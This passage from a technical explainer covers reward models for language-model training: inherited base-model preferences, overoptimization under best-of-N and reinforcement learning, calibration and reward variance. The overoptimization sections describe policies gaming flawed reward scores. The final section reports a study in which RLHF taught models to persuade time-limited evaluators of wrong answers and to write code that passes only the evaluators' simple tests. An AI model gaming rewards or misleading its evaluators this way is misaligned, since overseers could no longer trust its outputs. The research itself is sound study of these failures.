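The researchers then compared the two families across the whole vocabulary. The formula for an implicit reward works for almost any two language models, so it can be used to calculate the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. For each answer, this reward is the logarithm of the ratio of Llama's probability to Gemma's. Used directly, the logarithm gives too much weight to answers that neither model would write. If Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 50% and Gemma gives it 5%, the logarithm is 2.3. A meaningless token that is a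 thousand times more likely under Llama gets 6.9, even if its probability is only one in a billion. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which gives "Freedom" 0.63 and the meaningless token almost zero.

In a comparison of small Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma model (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size.

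The public reward models might have differed because their developers trained them differently, so the researchers trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the two was largest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. The Gemma-based reward model came to score words like "choice" higher, and the Llama-based one came to score words like "families" higher, but their scores did not converge.

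The researchers repeated the experiment with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. More data reduced the difference between the Llama- and Gemma-based reward models, but largely removing it took about 100,000 pairs or more. The source of the data mattered little. However, a reward model built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based one after training on 106,000 pairs. Public Llama- and Gemma-based reward models also differed clearly, even after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method that deliberately preserves the original model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

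These results come from one-word answers to very broad questions, which preference data rarely contains. The researchers cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer answers. They did not train chatbots on the rewards to see whether users would notice a difference. Their training runs adjusted only a small set of added weights, and training all the weights might remove more of the original preferences.

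These preferences are consistent within a model family, unlike the differences between random seeds. Llama-based reward models in an ensemble would probably all share them, so comparing their scores would not reveal them. Including reward models from several families would reveal the difference, but the developer would still have to decide which ranking to use.

### Misaligned or just inaccurate?

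A statistician might object that this is ordinary generalization error. Almost every machine-learning model gets worse on unfamiliar inputs, and an image classifier is not usually called misaligned because it makes more mistakes on photographs taken at night. A reward model that misjudges French summaries may have had correct labels and a sensible target. The remedies are also standard for generalization error. Hong and colleagues recommend collecting preference data from many different language models, and Christian and colleagues found that more data reduced the inherited preferences.

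The objection is right about the mechanism. This fault is different from a wrong target, because labeling more French summaries should reduce the errors on them but would not correct a wrong target.

The comparison with an image classifier leaves out two problems. First, a policy trained on a reward model's scores writes more of whatever the reward model overrates, whereas night photographs don't become more common because a classifier gets them wrong. Second, the reward model's errors can be systematic. Random errors on unfamiliar responses would partly cancel out over many prompts, but a tendency to overrate lists would not, and it can give a chatbot a habit that its developer never chose.

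More data doesn't always provide a correct answer. Annotators might well disagree over whether love or freedom is the greatest thing ever. In that case, neither family of reward models has made an error that labels could correct. The choice of base model has determined which answer scores higher, and the developer may not have known there was a choice to make between them.

If labels could correct an error, what we call the error matters less than the range of text the reward model is used to score. One of Razin and colleagues' math-trained reward models is good for picking math solutions but not for training a general chatbot, and a developer can't tell this from its accuracy on held-out math pairs.

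## What happens to small errors when a policy is optimized against the scores?

A reward model that rarely makes mistakes can still produce a bad policy. Optimization favors the highest-scoring responses, and some of those score highly only because the reward model overrates them. The harder a developer optimizes, the more of the policy's output can consist of these overrated responses.

### How a rare mistake becomes common

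*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example with three possible responses to a prompt, which we can call good, fair and bad. Their chances of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model writes the good response 49% of the time, the fair one 49% and the bad one 2%. The learned reward puts 60% of its weight on acceptability and 40% on a spurious feature that is strongest in the bad response. The resulting scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

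This reward model looks excellent on the starting model's output. It correctly ranks 92% of randomly sampled pairs of different responses, and its scores correlate at 0.88 with acceptability. Its only fault is overrating the bad response, which it scores 0.02 points above the good one.

The best policy under a KL penalty weights each starting probability by e^(score/β), so a smaller β means harder optimization.

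| β | Good | Fair | Bad | Average learned reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At β = 0.05, the good response's 0.14-point lead over the fair one multiplies its relative odds by 16, while the bad response's 0.02-point lead over the good one multiplies its odds by only 1.5. The policy mostly changes by writing the fair response less often, so acceptability rises. By β = 0.01, the fair response is almost gone, and the policy can only raise its average score further by writing the bad response more often. Below about β = 0.008, the policy is worse than the starting model, even though its average learned reward is higher than at any larger β.

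A rising average can also hide an error that is becoming more common. Between the starting model and β = 0.05, acceptability improves, but the bad response becomes more than twice as common. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that optimizing against a visual reward model can likewise make a robot succeed more often and also choose the wrong object more often. The paper uses the same exponential formula to show that this pattern and an outright decline lie on one continuum.

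Real reward models can overrate ordinary responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* presents a case study of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in their 2022 experiment with a gold reward model. When they optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against reward models with 3 million to 3 billion, two formulas fit the gold score:

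best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, whose gold score is set to 0. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, a describes the initial gain and b how strongly errors then lower the score. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

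For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.6 for N = 4 and 3.2 for N = 64. The researchers found their formulas by trial and error, so a good fit to the original data is only weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

Random error alone would not produce the decline. Suppose each score is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold reward. On average, each point gained in score then comes with half a point of gold reward, so the policy never gets worse as its score rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to distribution shift.

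Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their policies reached higher peaks. More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with less, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, while four times as much data improved it substantially.

A larger policy (6 billion parameters) gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It did not produce a better policy at any given KL divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

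The same curve appears when the reward comes from a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy was trained on medical questions, and its gold score on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps. The gold score then fell, while the score the policy was trained to raise kept climbing to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

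Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence, the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly like:

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so no method can do better than picking the best of those. The expected maximum of 2M normal draws grows like the square root of ln M. Moving further from the starting policy can't add information beyond what is in the labels.

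Under this rule, doubling the data adds only about 0.7 to the KL divergence that a developer can usefully allow. Doubling N in best-of-N sampling also increases the KL divergence by about 0.7, so twice as much data supports roughly twice as many samples.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed √(ln M) closely, although ln M fit about equally well for the smallest reward models. The researchers imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled responses, so they have not yet tested the rule on trained policies.

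### Retraining the reward model between rounds

If the decline comes from unfamiliar responses, developers can label some of those responses and train a new reward model. Many developers alternate between collecting labels and training the policy. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If a and b stay constant and the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, the final gold score is higher by:

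b × d × ln k

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled them. The researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model on the labels, then trained the policy on that model's scores.

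In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at similar KL divergences, and the learned reward was much closer to the gold reward. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked best. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts still did much better than the first round's, which had the same amount of data. So part of the improvement came from labeling the right responses rather than from having more labels.

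Policies did best when the researchers went back to the original model each round and trained it on the improved reward model. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. The prediction by Gao and colleagues assumes that each round continues from the last but moves the policy only a short distance. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per round with a very weak KL penalty, which was enough to damage the policy before the next reward model was ready.

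Retraining can't correct flaws in the gold model's own judgment, because that model supplied the labels in all four rounds.

### The top of the score distribution

For best-of-N sampling, we can calculate exactly which errors matter. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank the possible responses to a prompt by score and give each a quantile u between 0 and 1, so a response at u = 0.99 scores higher than 99% of the others. If Q(u) is the average true reward at that quantile, then:

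average true reward of best-of-N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

The factor N × u^(N−1) is the probability density for the highest of N random quantiles. With N = 1, every quantile counts equally. With N = 64, all the samples fall below the 99th percentile with probability 0.99^64, or 53%, so 47% of the selected responses come from the top 1%. In an ordinary accuracy test, only about 2% of random pairs include a response from the top 1%, so mistakes there hardly affect the measured accuracy.

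In the three-response example, Q is 0.6 for the lowest 49% of quantiles, 0.9 for the next 49% and 0.4 for the top 2%. The formula gives an average acceptability of 0.84 for best-of-4. By N = 19 the average is slightly lower than for a response picked at random, and by N = 64 it has fallen to 0.54.

Gui and colleagues proved that increasing N can reduce the true reward only if Q falls somewhere. Whether it falls near the top depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes. Suppose half of all responses are correct, with a true reward of 1, and the rest are incorrect, with a true reward of 0. Each score is the true reward plus an independent random error. A very high score could then come from a correct response or an unusually large error. The table shows the probability that a response is correct, given its score, for three error distributions of standard scale.

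| Error distribution | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 82% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Heavy-tailed (Cauchy) | 71% | 60% | 50.5% |

If errors are Gaussian, large ones are so rare that a response with an extreme score is almost certain to be correct, and best-of-N keeps improving as N grows. If errors follow a Laplace distribution, each additional point of error reduces the likelihood by the same factor, so beyond a certain score, a higher one is no further evidence that the response is correct, and best-of-N levels off. If errors are heavy-tailed, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so an extreme score is almost no evidence that the response is correct, and best-of-N eventually does no better than a random pick.

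In simulations with heavy-tailed errors, scores that correlated more strongly with the true reward delayed the decline in true reward but did not prevent it. Gaussian errors can also cause a decline if they are larger for worse responses, because the highest scores then go mostly to bad responses whose errors happen to raise their scores. In one simulation where this happened, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

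The researchers then looked for such failures in public data. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers: math, science questions, general knowledge, following instructions and writing code. Each prompt had 32 responses. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top eighth of responses by score was more accurate than the average response. All six exceptions were in writing code.

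One of the six showed a clear rise and fall, with accuracy peaking at N = 2 and dropping 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three others got worse as soon as N went above 1, losing between 8 and 17 points by N = 32. One of these had 340 billion parameters, so large models can get worse too. The study doesn't establish why code was different.

A separate experiment with up to 256 answers per math problem found no clear decline in accuracy when the reward models received the question and answer in the usual format. One reward model's accuracy did decline when it received only the answer, peaking at 4 answers per problem and falling 6 points by 256. The decline was no longer statistically clear when the researchers restored the usual format but masked the question, so the unfamiliar format may have caused part of the failure.

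### The pessimistic theory

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can score arbitrarily high on average with no gain in true reward, while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model in KL divergence.

Suppose the starting model writes a response with a score of a million once in a trillion tries. A policy that writes it once in 100,000 tries raises its average score by 10, because a million divided by 100,000 is 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.00015, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2. The policy behaves like the starting model 99.999% of the time, so its average true reward hardly changes, but its score and KL divergence make it look like a large improvement.

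If errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, the best policy's true reward keeps rising without limit as the KL penalty gets weaker, provided true reward has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they tested. Scores for text written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the starting model, and the average score would rise by less than 0.03 points. Their theorem shows only that harmful policies exist near the starting model. They think training would more likely move the policy far away, where the outcome could be good or bad.

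Failures are rare in the public data, which is consistent with light tails but does not rule out the pessimistic theory. With 32 responses per prompt, researchers can't see how a reward model behaves in the top 1%, and the effect of heavy tails may appear only at much larger N. All the tasks had checkable answers, so the results may not apply to qualities such as tone or the soundness of advice.

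The overall distribution of scores also predicts the danger poorly. Gui and colleagues used the spread of the highest scores to predict where limiting N would help, and did worse than chance. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this well, about as well as their own measure of true reward among the top-scoring responses. One of the reward models that made code worse was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, as was one of the two that Kwa and colleagues had tested.

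Overoptimization can happen without heavy tails. In the three-response example, no score is above 0.64, but the reward model overrates the worst response and underrates the other two. Its errors therefore depend on quality, whereas the reassuring theorem assumes they are independent of it. Kwa and colleagues think that assumption probably fails in practice.

### Light selection and heavy training

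Best-of-N can multiply the probability of a response by at most N, since the response must be among the N samples. Training can multiply it by far more. Suppose the starting model writes the bad response in the example once in a million tries instead of 2% of the time. The reward model's accuracy on sampled pairs is then almost perfect. Best-of-64 returns the bad response about 64 times in a million, and average acceptability is close to 0.9. With the same reward model, a policy trained with β = 0.001 writes it 99.9% of the time, and average acceptability is close to 0.4.

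It is hard to say how much best-of-N sampling matches a given amount of training. The KL divergence of best-of-64 is 3.2, while policies in the iterated training experiments went past 200. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-N to raise the gold score, and also to lower it. When they compared the methods by learned reward instead, the gold score curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

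Even light selection can lower the true reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calculates the effect of best-of-N on five possible outputs under two faulty reward functions. The first overrates two rare outputs, and the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.68 before falling toward 0.10. The second overrates a worthless output that the starting model already writes half the time, and the true reward falls as soon as selection begins. The coding failures that began at N = 2 followed this second pattern.

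A developer who can check some answers can use them to choose N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that calculates the best N from a sample of responses with both learned and true rewards. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose a limit on N and tested it on the other half. In the six problem cases, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points compared with always using N = 32. They warn that a curve still rising at N = 32 may not keep rising.

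Training can move the policy beyond the responses covered by a sample from the starting model, as in the Mirage experiment, so such a sample is less useful for checking a reward model used in training. The developer has to keep checking the policy's new responses against something other than that reward model.

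## Do the sizes of the scores mean anything?

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. The Bradley-Terry model converts each gap into the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response, so a gap of 2 points implies 88%. If annotators split 70–30, the right gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Either gap gives the same accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which response scored higher.

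*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that only the gaps between scores affect a reward model's predictions, so a score is not the chance that a response is correct. A single score doesn't imply any probability, and a response that scores 3 could be the best or the worst one available.

### How one label per pair inflates the gaps

Suppose 100 annotators judge a pair and 70 of them choose response A. The average training loss over all 100 choices is smallest when A's score is 0.85 higher than the other response's, so training on them penalizes a wider gap. If the dataset instead has only one choice for this pair, and that choice is A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.36 at a gap of 0.85 to 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5.

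Other pairs can limit the gap. If the reward model can't distinguish this pair from many similar ones, and 30% of those have the opposite label, the best gap for the whole group is still 0.85. But a large network can memorize individual pairs and widen each gap in the direction of its label. If it also gives wide gaps to new pairs, it will be overconfident about them.

Majority voting inflates the gaps even without memorization. When 70% of annotators prefer response A, the majority of three chooses A with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78%. A reward model that fits these majority labels perfectly has a gap of 1.29, which overstates how much annotators agree.

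*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes wider gaps between scores as a benefit of Bradley-Terry training, because they give reinforcement learning a stronger signal. It criticizes the scores for providing no trustworthy threshold for accepting a response. Collecting several labels per pair and training on all of them would make the gaps more accurate but wouldn't provide a threshold, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores would still leave the gaps unchanged.

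### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which LeVine and colleagues used in their translation tests. With the predictions sorted into bins by probability, the formula is:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |average predicted probability − observed frequency|

Suppose we test a reward model on 100 pairs and record the probability it implies for whichever response it scores higher.

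| Pairs in the bin | Average predicted probability | Ranked correctly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55% | 22 (55%) | 0 points |
| 40 | 75% | 26 (65%) | 10 points |
| 20 | 95% | 16 (80%) | 15 points |

The error is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 points. The reward model is overconfident, and its accuracy is 64%. If every pair in a bin has the same gap, halving all the scores reduces the error to about 2 points without changing any rankings.

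A low calibration error doesn't make a reward model useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that a predictor can get zero calibration error by always returning the average. A reward model that gives every response the same score does this, because it implies that each response in a pair has a 50% chance of winning, and half of all responses do win.

The Brier score doesn't have this weakness. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It is 0.25 for the reward model that scores everything equally and 0.23 for the overconfident one in the table. Even a perfectly calibrated reward model usually has a Brier score above zero, because it can't predict every choice.

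The order of the responses in each pair also affects how well calibrated a reward model looks. Datasets often put the chosen response first, so the first response wins every time, and even a well-calibrated model would look underconfident. The table avoids this by showing how often the higher-scoring response was the chosen one. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, counts each pair in both orders instead.

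### Calibrated to what?

An observed frequency can come from asking many people about one pair or from checking many pairs against an answer key. A reward model can be well calibrated to one kind of frequency and badly calibrated to the other.

Suppose annotators split 70–30 on each of 100 pairs, and the majority is always right. A reward model that scores the right response 0.85 higher on every pair is 70% confident in it, which matches the annotators' split. But the model is right on every pair, so its calibration error against the answer key is 30 points. A gap of 5 on every pair would give an error of less than 1 point against the answer key but 29 points against the annotators. The smaller gap suits a developer who wants to represent the spread of annotators' views, while a developer who wants to know whether an answer is correct needs the larger one.

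Preferences can be a poor guide to other probabilities too. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts events, not a reward model. The model read a description of a simulated robot about to push a cube past an object, and gave probabilities to 12 outcomes, such as the cube reaching its target or falling off the table. A simulated judge with access to the real outcome picked whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it. The researchers then trained the model on these choices with a Bradley-Terry loss, using the model's outcome probabilities as the Bradley-Terry strengths.

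Before this training, the model's estimates of the chance of an accident were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points on unfamiliar layouts. The training moved 33 to 43 points of probability onto outcomes that didn't occur in any of the 80 simulated versions of the situation. More comparisons didn't help. The loss function's optimum, which the researchers had calculated in advance, put about 38 points on such outcomes.

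For example, suppose the cube stops on the target 60% of the time, falls to the floor 40% of the time and never stops beside the target. When the cube stops on the target, "beside the target" is closer to the truth than "on the floor", so the judge prefers "beside the target" in 60% of comparisons between the two. Suppose also that all three pairs come up equally often, and that the judge calls "on the target" and "beside the target" a tie when the cube falls. If training ignores ties, the best-fitting probabilities are about 60% for the target, 21% for the floor and 18% for beside the target, even though the cube never stops there.

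The comparisons contained enough information. When Shi and colleagues used a loss that took the judge's rule into account, the same comparisons left no more than 1.4 points on outcomes that never occurred. They tested one language model on one simulated task, and the damage to decisions was small once they excluded physically impossible outcomes. An ordinary reward model is meant to predict which response wins a comparison, so its preference probabilities can still be right. But the experiment is a reason not to read its scores as probabilities of anything else, such as an answer being correct.

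### Tests of calibration

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt came with four responses, one of them correct. The researchers converted the four scores into probabilities that each response was the best, and compared these with how often the answer key marked that response correct, rather than with annotators' preferences.

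Reward models with lower calibration errors also tended to be more accurate, but the two rankings didn't match exactly. The link was strongest on safety prompts and on a category that tests whether the reward model notices off-topic answers, and weakest on math and on instructions with precise constraints. The researchers suggest that in these last two categories a small slip can make a response completely wrong, so the reward model's confidence is less informative about correctness.

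The formula in the appendix converts scores to probabilities by dividing each score by the sum of the four. The Bradley-Terry model instead requires raising e to the power of each score before dividing. If the researchers used the formula as printed, adding 10 to every score would change the probabilities, and the results would be weak evidence about Bradley-Terry calibration. The results also don't show whether better calibration leads to better policies.

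Thies and colleagues also proved that a model can be calibrated on every pair and still be wrong about how many users rank each item first. Suppose half of users prefer a short answer to a medium one and a medium one to a long one, and the other half have the reverse order. Users split evenly on every pair, so a model that gives all three answers equal scores is calibrated on every pair. But equal scores imply that a third of users like the medium answer best, when none of them do.

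A gap near zero is also ambiguous, because people may be evenly split or the reward model may have too little data to predict which response they prefer. *RewardUQ* tries to separate these cases by giving each score a margin of error. If two responses score 2 and 1, each with a margin of 0.3, the true gap could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6, so the preference probability is between 60% and 83%. With margins of 0.6, the range is 45% to 90%, so either response could be the preferred one.

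The researchers call a ranking confident if the two scores' ranges don't overlap. They compare reward models with the following formula, where α sets how much accuracy counts in addition to confidence:

ranking score = confident correct / (correct + α × incorrect) − confident incorrect / (incorrect + α × correct)

Suppose a reward model ranks 100 pairs correctly (40 confidently) and 10 incorrectly (2 confidently). Its ranking score is 0.20 if α is 0, 0.33 if α is 0.2 (the researchers' choice) and 0.35 if α is 1. The researchers also measure how far observed frequencies fall outside the predicted ranges. Very wide ranges would pass that test automatically, but the model would then rank few pairs confidently.

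The researchers tested four methods, including ensembles, on base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. No method was consistently best, and the base model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the base model fixed and trained only a small addition did much better when the base was already a reward model than when it was a general language model. The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

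Calibration errors mostly stayed below 10 points on the RewardBench benchmark, partly because the researchers chose training settings that kept the error within 5 points on validation data. They deliberately didn't train policies, so the study doesn't show which uncertainty estimates would help in reinforcement learning.

### Reward variance

In their work on reward models as teachers, Razin and colleagues examined whether the gaps are wide enough to learn from. They define reward variance, for a given prompt and policy, as:

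reward variance = average of (score − average score)² over the policy's responses

The variance of a reward model's scores equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses drawn independently at random from the policy. For three equally likely responses with scores of 0, 1 and 2, the variance is 0.67. With scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the ranking is the same, but the variance is 10,000 times smaller.

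Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a reward model gives the short answer about sleep 1.01, the long answer 1.00 and the wine answer 0. If a policy writes each answer a third of the time, the variance is 0.22. If it writes the short and long answers about equally often and the wine answer once in a million tries, the variance is 0.00003. Training with this reward model can stop the first policy from recommending wine, but it would have little effect on the second.

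During reinforcement learning, a response becomes more likely to the extent that its score exceeds the policy's average, so nearly equal scores hardly change the policy. The researchers proved that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least:

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum 10 times as long. The bound applies to both the target reward and the learned one, and to language models that write one token at a time. The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network itself. The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

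A policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model if the scores have low variance, meaning that every response the policy is likely to write gets nearly the same score. The researchers also proved that, for simplified policies in which every response has its own adjustable probability, a very inaccurate reward model can improve the target reward quickly. This reward model gives a high score to a single good response and gets almost every other comparison wrong, but it works because training needs to find only one good response. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy can be 0.2% or less.

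In the main experiment, the researchers trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters on seven rewards, using a public reward model as the gold reward. Five of the seven were reward models they trained on different mixes of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. The sixth was a version of the gold reward with the gaps compressed but the rankings unchanged, and the seventh was the gold reward itself. They put all seven on the same scale before comparing variance. Four of them are in the table.

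| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned from the dataset's responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with compressed gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, a learned reward model worked better than the gold reward. After one pass, the increase in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations cover only the six rewards other than the gold reward, and the researchers designed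 one of the six to produce slow learning, so accuracy may not be a disadvantage in general.

In preliminary tests, multiplying all the scores by a constant to increase their variance didn't change the pattern, even though doubling the scores quadruples the variance. Razin and colleagues note that when the variance is low, random noise in the sampled responses can outweigh the training signal, and larger scores amplify both the noise and the signal.

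Low variance in a reward model's scores weakens the training signal but doesn't make it wrong. The policy improves slowly if the rankings are right, and more training helps. With wrong rankings, it may improve quickly at first and then get worse, as some policies did in the longer runs. In a second experiment, one public reward model had the highest variance for every policy tested. Its own scores rose the most during training, but it was inaccurate, so the gold score didn't rise to match.

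A reward model whose scores have low variance can still be well calibrated. If 52% of users prefer one response to another, the gap between the two scores should be only 0.08. A wider gap would speed up training by exaggerating the preference.

### When the sizes matter

Miscalibration doesn't affect best-of-N sampling with a single reward model, as long as the model ranks the responses correctly. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use, however small or large the gaps between its scores are.

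In reinforcement learning, the gap between two responses' scores determines how far the policy shifts toward the preferred one. If every gap is too wide by the same factor, a developer can correct for this by raising β, the weight of the KL penalty. Uneven errors are harder to correct. Suppose the right gap is 2 for a pair of answers about sleep and 0.2 for a pair of poems, but the reward model gives both pairs a gap of 2. If the starting model writes both responses in each pair equally often and β is 1, the optimal policy writes the preferred poem 88% of the time instead of 55%. Raising β to 10 corrects the rate for the poem to 55%, but it also lowers the rate for the better sleep answer to 55%, when it should be 88%.

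Combining rewards can turn an error in the size of a score gap into an error in ranking. Suppose a developer adds the scores from two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Response A should score 0.5 higher than response B on helpfulness and 1 lower on safety, so B should win. If the helpfulness model inflates its gap to 2, A wins by 1. Best-of-N then picks the wrong response too, even though each reward model ranked the pair correctly on its own criterion.

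Calibration matters most directly when a system must decide whether to trust a score. A developer might accept the reward model's choice when its implied probability is at least 90% and otherwise ask a person. In the example with 100 pairs, that rule would accept the 20 pairs in the top bin, and 4 of those choices would be wrong, although the stated probabilities imply only 1. Shi and colleagues found a similar problem in their robot task. With a fixed risk threshold, the distorted probabilities made the system wrongly reject a push in about 13% of situations, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold fixed most of the problem, but required the true outcome frequencies that the comparisons were supposed to replace.

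For decisions like these, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends adding a calibration step that converts scores into probabilities. The developer can fit this step to held-out labels, as in the example where halving the scores reduced the error. The labels have to match the decision, so a filter for wrong answers needs an answer key rather than a record of which answers people liked. The calibration may fail on unfamiliar text, where a reward model's accuracy can fall faster than its confidence.

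## Can a reward model fit its labels perfectly and still have the wrong target?

Suppose annotators read pairs of answers about sleep and choose the more reassuring one, while the developer wants the one that leads to better sleep. With enough of these labels, a reward model could predict every choice with perfect calibration and still score reassuring answers above effective ones. Held-out pairs wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same annotators labeled them in the same way. More of these labels would only make the reward model better at predicting what people find reassuring.

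A spurious feature is easier to catch than a wrong target, which leaves the scores and labels in agreement on every pair. If annotators care about accuracy but the reward model relies on length, its scores contradict the labels on pairs where the longer response is less accurate.

Labels can fail to reflect the target because annotators can't tell a good answer from a merely persuasive one, or because they are answering a different question from the one the developer has in mind. The developer may also have chosen a signal that measures the target poorly.

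### Persuasive answers and correct ones

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and the training reward, which imitates that approval. They tested how training a policy on this reward affects correctness and approval.

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked. They could write and run their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

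The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one based on human judgments of similar arguments and one based on general chat preferences. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because they had noticed that students usually relied on a few simple tests. The last column in the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

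| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| General chat preferences | +9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. When correctness itself was the reward, the outputs became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled evaluators far less often.

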